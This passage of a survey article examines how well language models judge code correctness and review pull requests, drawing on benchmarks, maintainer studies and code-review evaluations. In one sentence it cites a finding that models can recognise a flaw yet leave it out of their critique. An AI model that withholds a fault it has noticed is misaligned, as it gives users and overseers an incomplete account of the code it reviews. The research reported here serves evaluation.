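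Jin and Chen's result applies to explanations given after a verdict. Explanations given before the verdict can inform it, as they did in Mahmud's experiment. I expect this to hold for Python too, but the two studies used different models and programming languages.

When models gave the verdict before the reason, the two sometimes contradicted each other. In one of Mahmud's examples, Gemma 4 approved a module, then wrote that it computed XOR instead of the specified XNOR, its opposite, and was buggy. There were 15 such contradictions, and putting the reason first resolved all of them correctly. Jin and Chen found 147 contradictions in Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers, and in 88% of them the verdict was "yes" while the explanation described a fault. They don't report how many of those programs were faulty, so the model may have hallucinated some of the faults. A merge gate that uses only the verdict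 would accept the code whether or not the fault was real.

### Whether the judge found the fault

A judge can reject a faulty program because of a requirement it made up. It would probably have raised the same complaint about the correct version, so the rejection is no evidence that it detected the fault. Some of these rejections can be identified by having the judge review the correct version too. GPT-4.1 rejected 112 of Mahmud's 114 faulty modules, but it judged both versions correctly for only 46 designs.

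Jin and Chen had GPT-4o compare the models' explanations for correctly rejected programs with the labels on the faults. Depending on the model and benchmark, the explanation matched the fault's category in 38% to 75% of cases and its symptom, such as incorrect output, in 91% to 100%. Matches were most common for missing logic, at 81%, compared with 47% for operator misuse.

Neither measure quite shows whether the model found the fault. One of Jin and Chen's own examples is a function that counts the digits of a number. Written in the usual way, it looks like this:

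```python
def count_digits(n):
    count = 0
    while n != 12:        # correct: n != 0
        n //= 10          # drop the last digit
        count += 1
    return count
```

The model's explanation correctly located the fault in the condition `n != 12` and said that the loop should continue until the number reaches 0. Jin and Chen still count its fault category as a mismatch, because it described missing logic and the label is value misuse. They count the symptom as correct, although the explanation got part of it wrong. It claimed that the loop would stop too early for 11223305, but dropping digits from that number never produces 12, so a loop like this one would run forever. The category measure is too strict here, and the symptom measure is too lenient, since "incorrect output" fits almost any broken program.

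Mahmud asked the more useful question of whether the explanation names the real defect. Two models graded all 1,309 correct rejections of faulty modules, a third settled disagreements, and 94% of the explanations passed. Llama 3.3 70B did much worse, calling 74% of the faulty modules buggy but correctly explaining the fault in only 41%. A person checked the explanations that the graders had marked as false claims and confirmed 48 of 50. No person checked the explanations that passed, so 94% may be a little high.

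A newer model also gave better reasons than an older one in a test on physics simulations. In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) planted small defects in 32 Python programs and had two Gemini models judge whether each program was valid. When Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly called a program invalid, its explanation identified none of the planted defects 31% of the time, even with extended reasoning. In one run without extended reasoning, it reported that the simulation produced invalid numbers but attributed them to the calculation of a shock wave's speed, which was correct, rather than to a reversed sign on another line. Gemini 3.7 Flash named at least one real defect every time. Both models could run the code before giving these explanations, so their results are loosely comparable at best with those of judges that only read code.

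Results for security reviews are less encouraging. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) reports that models' reasoning about vulnerabilities contained errors about as often when their verdicts were correct as when they were wrong. A model that graded the reasoning as a whole missed 86.8% of the cases in which a structured audit had found certain errors. This is a reason to be cautious about any study in which one model grades another's explanations.

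If the judge has to supply a counterexample, an input that makes the program fail, no grader is needed because running the program on that input checks the answer. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small open model, called 62% of faulty MBPP programs buggy, and 61% of its counterexamples were valid. Larger models would presumably do better, but even a valid counterexample doesn't show that the judge has identified the faulty line.

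### Famous exercises and small edits

HumanEval and MBPP have been public since 2021, and models may have seen the correct solutions many times in training. A model that remembers a solution could notice a changed line without working out what the change does, so the false-acceptance rates would be lower than on unfamiliar code. Memorization can't explain every verdict, though, since GPT-4o rejected more than a quarter of the correct HumanEval solutions.

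The same doubt applies to some results for current models. Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, collected 226 published cases in which a programming tool broke a short Java program while reorganising it. GPT-5.4 recognised 93.8% of them, but the researchers caution that they cannot rule out memorisation. All 226 cases were faulty, so a model that called every program faulty would have scored 100%. An ordinary compiler catches the errors in 185 of the cases.

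Planted edits may also be easier to spot than natural bugs. For 42 of the circuit designs, Mahmud had both a natural bug and an automatic edit that changed a single operator or value. Across the twelve models, the judges accepted 28 of 504 modules with natural bugs and 9 of 504 with automatic edits. Mahmud suggests this is because an automatic edit changes one visible symbol, while a model's own mistake sits in code it generated to look right. A person chose the HumanEval bugs, but most are small changes to a textbook solution, so they fall somewhere between the two.

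The labels can also be wrong. Jin and Chen note that a benchmark's reference solution may implement only one of several reasonable readings of the requirement, which would make some of the false rejections debatable. Mahmud found that in six of the original 120 pairs, the "faulty" module was logically equivalent to the correct one and failed only because of how the simulator handled timing. Those six pairs accounted for half of the apparent false acceptances until Mahmud removed them.

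## Model-written code approved although it fails its tests

Judges that catch nearly every planted bug can still approve much of the faulty code that models write by accident. Crupi and colleagues had eight models write functions, ran tests to see which worked, and asked the same eight models to judge every function. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, accepted half of the Java functions that failed their tests.

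### Eight models judge one another's functions

The problems came from CoderEval, a benchmark of 230 Java and 230 Python functions, each with a description, a reference solution and tests. The researchers removed problems with unreliable tests, which left 184 in Java and 190 in Python. GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and six smaller open models wrote solutions, and the researchers added the human reference solutions. Each judge assessed 2,686 functions. For each one, it received the description, signature and code, reasoned step by step, and answered yes or no.

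| Judge | Language | Failing functions accepted | Passing functions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | Java | 50% | 72% |
| GPT-4-turbo | Python | 35% | 46% |
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | Java | 79% | 82% |

A judge that guessed without reading the code would accept the same share of failing and passing functions. DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, the smallest model, did barely better than guessing. GPT-4-turbo accepted fewer failing functions in Python than in Java, but only because it was stricter in Python, where it also rejected more than half of the passing functions. Its chance-corrected agreement with the tests was 0.21 in Java and 0.10 in Python, where 1 is perfect agreement. All eight judges are old, and current models are far stronger.

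To test whether the judges' correct approvals were luck, the researchers also took 332 working functions that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had accepted and made two new versions of each. They created a buggy version with a mutation tool, which makes small random edits. They wrote the other by hand without changing what the code does, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop.

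Both models rejected at least 88% of the buggy versions, and GPT-4-turbo rejected 97% of those in Python. But GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21% of the harmless Java rewrites and 36% of the Python ones, although it had accepted the originals. It will therefore reject some buggy versions without detecting the bug.

Even allowing for that, the mutants seem to have been much easier to catch than the models' own bugs. One reason may be that every mutant was made from a function that both judges had accepted, which probably excluded the hardest problems.

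Crupi and colleagues read 15 false acceptances from each model, 120 in all, to find out why judges accepted wrong code. In 37% of them, the judge missed a bug, such as a missing null-value check that the description required. In 32%, the judge lacked the information that the function had to use a particular object or other element from the surrounding code. In 27%, the description was ambiguous, and the researchers don't count these as real failures of the judge.

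These percentages give the 1.3B model as much weight as GPT-4-turbo, so they can't be used to break down GPT-4-turbo's 50%. They do suggest that a judge with access to the whole project would make fewer of these mistakes. It's hard to say how many fewer, because the judges were no more effective on the functions that didn't depend on other code in the project.

### Asking a model about code it has just written

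In *Fight Fire with Fire* (2024), Yu, Liu and colleagues had each model judge only its own work. They asked GPT-3.5, and in a smaller experiment GPT-4, to write a correct function from a description. They ran the function on tests the model had not seen, then asked the model about it in one of three ways.

The direct question asked whether the code was correct, yes or no. The guiding question stated that the code was wrong and asked whether that was true. For the test report, the model wrote test cases, worked out their results without running the code, and drew a conclusion. The table gives the results for Python solutions to HumanEval problems.

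| Question | GPT-3.5: failing programs accepted, of 48 | GPT-3.5: passing programs rejected, of 116 | GPT-4: failing programs accepted, of 36 | GPT-4: passing programs rejected, of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 42 | 0 | 27 | 5 |
| Guiding | 28 | 31 | 13 | 19 |
| Test report | 45 | 3 | 33 | 2 |

Yu and colleagues report an average error rate of 39% for the direct question on code generation. This is much lower than 42 out of 48 because it is a share of all the programs, including the ones that worked. Of the failing programs alone, GPT-3.5 accepted between 83% and 98%, depending on the benchmark and programming language.

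The guiding question helped catch more bugs, but it also made both models reject more working code. The test report hardly helped, probably because the tests were never run. In one report, GPT-3.5 checked a correct function that adds the cubes of the first three even numbers. It gave the expected result as 216, with the correct sum, 8 + 64 + 216 = 288, in brackets beside it. It then concluded that the function was wrong because it returned 288.

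These results look very different from Jin and Chen's, although both studies used HumanEval. Jin and Chen's GPT-4o judge accepted only 4 of 164 programs with planted bugs, while GPT-4 accepted 27 of the 36 programs it had written that failed their tests. GPT-4o's strictness explains some of the difference, since it also rejected about a quarter of the correct programs. But GPT-4 with the guiding question rejected 15% of its correct programs and still accepted 36% of the wrong ones.

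GPT-4o is a newer model, which may explain part of the remaining difference. The programs also differed, because the planted bugs were spread over all 164 problems, whereas GPT-4's own bugs came only from problems it had failed to solve.

A blogger found that the question had a similar effect on much newer models. In Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped*, five models wrote code for ten situations that often cause production failures and then reviewed it, in over 3,000 trials. In open-ended reviews, the models named the critical failure 13% of the time. When the blogger asked directly what could go wrong, the models named it every time.

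One task was a function that retries a failed request, waiting one second, then two, then four. Every client waits the same lengths of time, so after an outage thousands can retry at the same moment and overload the server again. The usual fix is to add a random amount to each wait. Between 4% and 63% of the open-ended reviews mentioned the problem, depending on the model. When asked what would happen if 1,000 clients called the function simultaneously, the models explained the problem and recommended the fix.

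In another case, the code loaded an entire database table into memory at once, but the review praised it for reading the table row by row.

The post is not peer-reviewed, and the contrast between 13% and 100% is less impressive than it looks because a question about 1,000 simultaneous clients reveals most of the answer. The blogger reports no results for the same questions about code without the fault. This omission matters because leading questions also produce more false alarms, as the guiding question did in Yu and colleagues' experiment. The post's results do fit Saunders and colleagues' finding that models can recognise a flaw but leave it out of a critique.

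### Leniency and shared blind spots

A model might accept its own faulty code because it is lenient towards code that looks like its own. If so, it should accept more of its own code whether or not the code works. It might also misread the requirement while writing the code and then misread it the same way while reviewing. In that case, it should accept more of its own wrong code, but not more of its correct code. Some models' bugs may also be hard for every reviewer to catch, which would have nothing to do with self-review.

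Crupi and colleagues measured self-bias as the share of an author's functions that a judge accepted minus the share that passed the tests. GPT-4-turbo's figure was 0.41 for its own Java functions and between 0.19 and 0.35 for those of the other models. The difference was statistically significant, but the researchers classed its size as negligible. They found no self-bias in the other judges.

The trouble with this measure is that it also depends on how good the author is. Using the earlier notation, where *w* is the share of wrong programs, *a* the false-acceptance rate and *r* the false-rejection rate, it equals

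*wa* − (1 − *w*)*r*.

A judge that had GPT-4-turbo's overall Java rates (*a* = 50% and *r* = 28%) and treated every author's code alike would have a measured bias of 0.27 for an author whose code is wrong 70% of the time and 0.11 for one whose code is wrong half the time. GPT-4-turbo probably wrote fewer wrong functions than the other models did, in which case the measure understates its leniency towards its own code.

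The same problem affects the finding that all eight judges underrated human-written code. Every human function in the study had passed its tests, so a judge could only rate it correctly or too low. Still, GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human Java functions but only 28% of all the Java functions that passed. It may be harsher on human code, or the human solutions may be harder to judge because some of them solve problems that the models couldn't.

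*The Counterfeit Conundrum* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared judges more directly. The researchers collected "counterfeits", wrong programs that pass some weak check. For HumanEval, the check was passing at least 10% of an extended set of tests. They gave each judge equal numbers of correct and counterfeit programs written by several open models.

Two of the open models and GPT-3.5 were right about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and most of their mistakes were accepting incorrect programs. GPT-4 was right about 80% of the time and was not biased towards accepting. The models did no worse on their own counterfeits than on those of other models, though this comparison excludes GPT-4, which judged only other models' code. Counterfeits written by stronger models were no harder to judge.

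One of Gu and colleagues' examples suggests why different models might miss the same bugs. GPT-4 received a function that should check whether every opening bracket has a closing one, and had to predict what it returns for `"()"`. The function starts like this:

```python
def correct_bracketing(brackets):
    if ")" in brackets:
        return False
    # the remaining lines match up the brackets correctly
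```

The string contains a closing bracket, so the function returns false immediately. GPT-4 reasoned that the closing bracket comes after an opening one and that the condition therefore does not apply. It worked out what a correct function would do rather than what this one does. Any model that can guess a program's purpose could make this mistake, whoever wrote the program.

GPT-4 also dismissed faults that it had found. It identified that one program ignored capital consonants but accepted it, assuming that the input would contain only lower-case letters. The program failed one of the examples in its own description.

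*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested newer judges on competitive programming problems. Each judge saw a correct and an incorrect solution and had to choose the correct one. Both solutions came from the same author, so general leniency towards that author could not affect the choice, although a blind spot still could. The table shows how often three of the judges chose correctly, and the average for all twelve judges in this comparison.

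| Judge | Code by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Code by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Code by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% (own) | 90% | 83% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 61% | 73% (own) | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 86% | 70% (own) |
| Average of twelve judges | 62% | 79% | 69% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst on its own code, as did the other eleven judges, apparently because the bugs in that code were harder to spot. It scored 11 points above the judges' average there, the same lead it had on Claude's code, so its low score probably doesn't reflect a blind spot for its own bugs.

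Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the better candidate for a blind spot. It was 6 points below average on its own code, and 1 and 3 points below on code from the other two models. But with 325 pairs of Claude's solutions, sampling error alone could account for much of that difference.

Both studies may have missed the cases in which self-review would be most likely to fail. Jiang and colleagues discarded any problem on which the solutions from the model that wrote them were all correct or all wrong, and Gu and colleagues kept only problems with enough correct and counterfeit programs. These rules exclude problems that a model misunderstands so consistently that it never solves them.

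Choosing between two programs is also easier than judging one on its own, as a merge gate must. When Jiang and colleagues had ten of the judges score each solution separately on a scale of 1 to 5, the correct and incorrect solutions received the same score in 37% to 60% of pairs.

### Whole patches from coding agents

Coding agents produce patches, which are sets of edits to an existing project. SWE-bench and similar benchmarks check each patch with two groups of hidden tests. The first group fails on the original code and should pass once the patch fixes the reported problem. The second group already passes and should still pass after the patch.

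In Shen and colleagues' study of Django changes, the Claude reviewers approved wrong changes in 290 of 495 reviews (59%), even though they could run code. All of these changes had passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, so a reviewer should do better on changes that fail them.

Some developers have models judge patches without running any code, because setting up a working copy of every project takes a lot of computing and effort. *SWE-World* (2026) prompts a model to simulate the tests and return 1 if all would pass and 0 if any would fail. The result serves as a reward, so a false acceptance would reward a patch that doesn't work. The prompt also tells the model to look for differences between the patch and the known correct one, so even a very accurate simulator would not show that models can review patches without a correct one for comparison.

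Another way to test a reviewer is to let it revise the patch and check whether the patch then passes. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) reports such a test on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An agent wrote a patch without running tests, and a reviewer guided by advice prepared in advance could then revise it.

| | Passes after review | Fails after review |
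|---|---|---|
| Passed before review | 405 | 2 |
| Failed before review | 8 | 85 |

Review fixed only 8 of the 93 failing patches. The reviewer may have approved the other 85, or it may have noticed faults in some and failed to repair them. Either way, someone who relies on the review to produce working code is left with patches that fail. The reviewer also altered 86 of the patches that passed both before and after review.

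In a smaller comparison on 44 selected tasks, the original patches resolved 33. After a review with the kit, the patches also resolved 33, and after an ordinary review without it, they resolved 32. In both reviews, the model started with the messages from the session in which it had written the patch. This may have made it harder for the model to take a fresh look at the problem, but the comparison did not include a reviewer that started without those messages.

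### What the tests miss

All the rates in this section are accurate only if the tests are correct, and sometimes the tests are wrong. When Crupi and colleagues checked CoderEval, the reference solution failed its own tests on 20 Java and 39 Python problems. On 26 other Java problems, a function that did nothing, or only returned a fixed value such as 0, passed every test. If a judge had correctly rejected such a function, that would have counted as a false rejection.

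Coding agents often write tests to check a patch. These tests usually have to fail on the original code and pass with the known correct patch. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests meeting this requirement can still accept wrong patches or reject correct ones. For example, if a function crashes on an empty list when it should return 0, a test that only checks for a crash meets the requirement but also accepts a patch that returns −1. The researchers collected 82,579 patches from coding agents to measure how well generated tests separate correct patches from wrong ones.

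METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied whether project maintainers would accept patches that pass the tests in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and decided whether they would merge each one. They worked on GitHub as they normally would, without being told which patches came from a model. Automated checks were unavailable, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests.

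The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the model patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

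The maintainers turned down a third of the human patches, so they may have just been picky. To check this, METR counted a patch as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the models still scored roughly half as high as they did on the tests.

The gap depends on who was reviewing. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, which had two maintainers, and 43 points for pytest, which had one. The pytest maintainer may have been stricter.

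Maintainers refused some patches because they didn't fix the problem, some because they broke other code, and some because the code was poor in style or didn't follow the project's standards, so a refused patch is not necessarily buggy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its patches that passed the tests without properly fixing the problem. Claude Opus 4 improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet mainly by producing patches whose only fault was code quality.

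In the *SWE-Proof* audit, about a quarter of test-passing patches failed new tests, which gives a better idea of how common functional faults are. The figure is lower for security fixes in *SecProbe* (2026), where an expert judged 8 of 100 test-passing patches incomplete. But the expert looked only at patches on which two model ratings differed by more than 20 points out of 100, so a problem missed in both ratings would have gone unnoticed.

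Bugs that the tests miss can make a judge look better than it is. In a made-up example, 400 of 1,000 patches fail the tests, and a judge approves 120 of those and 540 of the 600 that pass. People then find bugs in 90 of the passing patches, 60 of which the judge had approved.

| | According to the tests | After people find 90 more bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patches approved | 120 of 400 (30%) | 180 of 490 (37%) |
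| Correct patches rejected | 60 of 600 (10%) | 30 of 510 (6%) |
| Share of approved patches that are wrong | 18% | 27% |

The judge rejects a smaller share of correct code than the tests suggested, but its approvals are also less reliable. The false-acceptance rate rises here because the judge missed a larger share of the bugs that the tests had missed than of the bugs they had caught. This seems plausible for subtle bugs, but the rate would fall for a judge that was good at finding them.

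Tests that reject correct patches cause the opposite error, because a judge that rightly approves such a patch appears to have accepted a wrong one. METR had maintainers look at 31 test-failing patches, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem. The sample was small and not random. Overly strict tests may be a bigger problem in the Django study, so some of the 290 approvals there may reflect reasonable readings of the bug report.

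## Review agents tested on real pull requests with known bugs

Unlike a failed test, a bug that developers found and fixed in a real project comes with a description of the fault, so researchers can check whether a reviewer's comment was about the right problem. Two benchmarks from 2026 use such bugs. On Yang and colleagues' CRBugBench, the best review agent identified 71.9% of the bugs within its first five comments. On CR-Bench-v2, the best systems that Pereira and colleagues tested identified about 33%.

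### Tracing a bug to the change that introduced it

One task in CR-Bench-v2 comes from a part of Django that turns web addresses in a text into links. If somebody types an exclamation mark after an address, the mark should stay outside the link. A simplified version of the faulty code looks like this:

```python
import html

def split_end(url):
    plain = html.unescape(url)        # turns "&lt" into "<"
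    kept = plain.rstrip("!.,")        # drops punctuation at the end
    if kept == plain:
        return url, ""
    tail = url[len(kept):]
    link = url[:len(kept) - len(plain)]
    return link, tail
```

For `x.com!`, the function correctly returns `x.com` and `!`. But web pages write the character `<` as a code such as `&lt`, and the function measures the decoded address but cuts the original. With `x.com/?q=1&lt!`, `kept` is 11 characters long, so the function cuts the original after 11 characters and leaves `lt!` as the tail. The page then shows a correct link followed by a stray `lt!`. The fix counts the punctuation marks that `rstrip` removed, one in this case, and cuts that many characters from the end of the original.

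To make this bug into a review task, the researchers work backwards.

1. They start with the bug report and its fix, which replaces the lines that compute `tail` and `link`.
2. They take the code as it was just before the fix and run `git blame`, a command that lists the commit that last changed each line.
3. They look up the pull request that contained this commit. Here it is an earlier change to how Django handles punctuation after addresses with such codes.
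4. They give that pull request to a reviewer without mentioning the bug.
5. Language models compare each review comment with a description of the bug. A comment that the function mixes up the two lengths counts as a detection, and a comment about a missing test does not.

### When the tracing blames the wrong change

`git blame` finds the last change to a line, which may not be the change that made it wrong. If somebody had renamed `plain` to `decoded` between the faulty pull request and the fix, the command would point to the renaming. The benchmark would then record a missed bug for an agent that correctly found nothing wrong with the renaming.

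An example in the appendix to Pereira and colleagues' paper may be a real case of this. The known bug is a crash when Django deletes a database index, because the search for the index can also match a uniqueness rule on the same columns. One review comment on the blamed pull request describes set literals and comprehensions, a compact Python notation, "used throughout this PR", which sounds like a syntax clean-up. The line just above the faulty code uses this notation but the faulty line does not, so the clean-up may have changed only the neighbouring line. The published example is too short to settle this.

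Some bugs can't be traced with `git blame`. *AgentSZZ* (2026) cites figures for the Linux kernel, where 17.47% of fixes delete or modify no lines, and in another 7.20% of cases, the fix and the original mistake are in different files. A typical fix of the first kind adds a forgotten check. A benchmark that relies on `git blame` will therefore contain too few bugs in which the programmer left something out.

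It is also hard to measure how often the tracing is right. In *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that researchers who check the results by hand are usually not developers of the project and can misjudge them. They instead collected fixes in which the developers themselves had named the commit that caused the bug.

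Language models now identify the commit that introduced a bug more accurately than the older algorithms. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026) reports a gain of at least 9 percentage points in F1, a score that combines precision and recall, on four sets of bugs. The simpler of its two agents scored 0.76 to 0.89 when the fix and the original mistake were in the same function, but 0.47 to 0.75 when they were in different functions.

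Both review benchmarks include a check against blaming the wrong pull request. Yang and colleagues ranked the candidates by how many of the blamed lines came from one pull request and kept the top 12 from each project. They then had Claude Opus 4.8 check whether those lines had introduced the bug, which removed 432 of 1,168 candidates (37%). Pereira and colleagues kept a bug only if all the blamed lines led to the same pull request. That pull request may still be the wrong one, since it may only have renamed something in those lines.

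DeepSource, which sells code review software, doubts that the method can work. It reports in *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* that it tried to build a test set from past reviews and bug fixes but found the results too noisy.

### What CRBugBench found

Half of CRBugBench's 1,000 public tasks depend on tracing. The other half are bugs that a human reviewer pointed out before the pull request merged and that the author then fixed. To find these, Yang and colleagues sampled 8,639 review discussions and used a language model to discard those about style, naming or similar matters, which left 865 bugs. In these tasks, the agent reviews the version of the code that the human reviewer commented on. The final tasks come from 98 popular projects in five programming languages, and the median pull request adds or removes 189 lines.

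In the audit of 40 bugs, a task counted as valid only if it contained a concrete defect that a reviewer could have detected from the available material. The 37 valid tasks imply a validity rate between about 80% and 97%, so even a perfect reviewer might score noticeably below 100%.

The table shows how many bugs six of the ten models identified in their first five comments. All of them used GitHub's Copilot command-line tool and its standard review instructions. The last two columns are averages over both kinds of bug.

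| Model | Bugs found before merge | Bugs found after merge | Comments per review | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 6.3 | $2.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 2.8 | $1.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 3.1 | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | 3.1 | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 2.3 | $1.22 |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% | 3.1 | $0.13 |

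Every model did worse on the bugs that people found after the merge. This is expected, because those bugs had got past every reviewer, while a person had spotted each of the earlier ones just by reviewing the change. The second column is the better guide for a team that wants a model to catch what its own reviewers miss. Some of the gap may also come from tracing errors, which affect only the later bugs.

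Averaged over both kinds of bug, recall rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 in February to 71.9% with Claude Opus 5 in July. Most of this gain came from comments after the first. If only the first comment counts, Opus 4.6 scores about 36% and Opus 5 about 42%. Opus 4.6 wrote about two comments per review, so counting up to five made little difference, whereas Opus 5 wrote about six. The extra comments identified real bugs, but CRBugBench does not measure how many of the other comments are wrong, so the extra effort of reading the longer reviews is unknown.

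In a smaller test, newer models did not always score higher than older ones. Factory, which sells a coding agent, tested 13 models on 167 known bugs in 50 pull requests and scored them by F1, which penalises spurious comments. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56.4%, below the older Opus 4.6 at 59.8%, and GPT-5.2 came first with 60.5%. With only 50 pull requests, differences this small may be due to chance.

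### The same agents on a company's private code

Yang and colleagues also built 800 tasks from two repositories at one large company, which contain software for online collaboration and office work. These repositories have more than 100,000 source files on average, compared with about 3,000 for the public projects. Recall fell by up to 25.5%. (The paper uses the percent sign for percentage points elsewhere, so this is probably a fall of 25.5 points.)

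Only 22.8% of the private bugs were visible in the diff alone, compared with 46.1% of the public ones, and adjusting for this accounted for about 20% of the drop. No model can have seen the private code in training, so the rest could come from memorisation of the public projects. It could also come from specialised knowledge that the private code requires, or from something else that the researchers did not measure.

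Newer models also did better than older ones on the private code, so the improvement since February is not just due to their having seen more of the public fixes.

### What more computation buys

The simplest way to spend more is to let a model reason for longer. Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna at several levels of reasoning effort. Its recall rose from about 36% at the lowest level to about 57% at the highest, while its cost rose 23-fold. Luna is cheap even at high effort, so a team might reasonably pay for the extra reasoning.

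Copilot's standard prompt discourages minor findings. The researchers also tested a prompt requesting a comprehensive list ranked by severity. For GPT-5.6 Sol, they then compared this alternative prompt with several ways of combining agents. The gains below are averages over bugs found before and after the merge, calculated from the paper's results.

| Change to GPT-5.6 Sol's review | Gain in recall within five comments | Cost compared with a standard review |
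|---|---|---|
| Prompt for a comprehensive list | 5.3 points | 0.9 times |
| A second agent revises the review | 2.2 points | 2.1 times |
| An agent merges three separate reviews by Sol | 3.5 points | 3.6 times |
| An agent merges five separate reviews by Sol | 4.7 points | 5.5 times |
| An agent merges three reviews by different models | 2.5 points | 3.5 times |
| A lead agent sends sub-agents to investigate | 1.2 points | 3.6 times |

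Differences of a point or two could easily be noise, but the prompt did at least as well as anything else and cost slightly less than the standard review. Sol seems to have detected some bugs but left them out of its reviews. Claude Opus 5 already wrote long reviews, and the same prompt did not raise its recall within five comments, though it helped slightly when ten comments counted.

The poor result for mixing models is surprising, because different models tend to miss different bugs. In *LLM Code Reviews*, an independent researcher's study of one organisation's code, 87 of the 154 confirmed defects were each found by only one model. Pooling several models' findings should therefore have helped a lot. But in CRBugBench, the merging agent's final list was only slightly longer than an ordinary review by Sol, so the agent may have discarded many bugs that only one model had found. The CRBugBench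 researchers did not report how many bugs the separate reviews contained before the merge, which would settle the question.

DoorDash tested its own reviewer on 105 past pull requests and reports a bigger benefit from using several models. A "scout" model marks suspicious places in the change, and a second model investigates them. The company weights bugs by severity, with a critical bug counting eight times as much as a minor one.

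| Set-up | Weighted recall | Recall of high-severity and critical bugs | Cost per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 scout, Claude Opus 4.8 reviewer | 53.6% | 52.8% | $3.91 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 30.7% | 51.7% | $0.75 |

The two-stage reviewer's advantage came almost entirely from less serious bugs. Adding a scout did not help every model, since GPT-5.5 fell from 30.7% alone to 19.9% with a GPT-5.5 scout. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.2% alone. The best combination, Kimi K2.6 as the scout and Claude Fable 5 as the reviewer, scored 65.2%. These percentages are not comparable with CRBugBench's because DoorDash's list of real bugs includes some that the tested reviewers found.

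The harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, can matter as much as the number of agents. In *OpenCodeReview*, one model scored 25.1% on an F1-type measure with Alibaba's review tool and 11.6% with Anthropic's Claude Code. Alibaba's tool used between a fifteenth and a fifth as many tokens. The test scored reviews against expert-verified comments, many of which were not about bugs. Yang and colleagues also got better results from Copilot than from Claude Code. With Claude Code, Opus 5 launched an average of nine sub-agents per review, which sharply raised the cost.

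### What CR-Bench-v2 found

Pereira and colleagues built 584 review tasks from SWE-bench, which pairs bug reports with fixes, by tracing each bug to an earlier pull request. They tested reviewers on the 174 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the part of the benchmark that people had checked. All are in Python, and 63 are from Django.

They tested four models in two setups, making eight systems. In the first setup, each model received the pull request's title, description and diff and wrote its review in a single call. In the second, called Reflexion, they then gave the model its own review and told it to look for bugs it had missed. The ninth system was Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, which they installed on copies of the projects. Three judge models scored the comments, and the table shows the average scores.

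| Model | Known bugs found, single call | Known bugs found, Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.9% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 23.4% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.0% | 21.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.1% | 13.4% |

All four models did better when they looked again, though GPT-5.2's improvement was small enough that it could be due to chance. With only 174 tasks, each figure near 33% is uncertain by about seven points either way.

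Gemini Code Assist found 8.1% of the known bugs, although the judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. A team that looked only at how useful the comments seemed could easily overestimate how many bugs this reviewer catches.

The 78% figure is unreliable. It averages the results from three models that judged the same comments: 98.1% from GPT-5.4, 77.7% from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 58.1% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The instructions also told the judges to call a comment noise only if it was really annoying or unhelpful. For GPT-5.2 with Reflexion, the share of useful comments ranged from 43.8% to 99.4% depending on the judge and the wording of its instructions. The share of known bugs found varied far less, from 29.3% to 34.5%.

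Three experienced developers at the researchers' company labelled 60 of the comments as a known bug, another valid point or noise. Each pair of developers agreed on only 48% to 75% of the comments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority label on 72%, and its most common error was to label a comment about the known bug as another valid point. If that holds for the other comments, the detection rates based on its labels are slightly too low.

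### Why one benchmark gives 72% and the other 33%

Both studies tested GPT-5 mini, which allows a rough comparison.

| Test | GPT-5 mini | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| CRBugBench, bugs found before merge | 54.7% | 79.6% |
| CRBugBench, bugs found after merge | 33.4% | 64.2% |
| CR-Bench-v2, single call | 23.4% | 28.9% |
| CR-Bench-v2, Reflexion | 33.7% | 33.7% |

CR-Bench-v2 contains only bugs that people fixed later, so the fair comparison is with the second row, where GPT-5 mini scores almost the same as it does with Reflexion. Most of the difference between the headline figures therefore seems to arise because CRBugBench includes a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, and because half of its tasks are the easier bugs that reviewers had already caught. The experiments within CRBugBench support both explanations, showing large differences between models and between the two kinds of bug.

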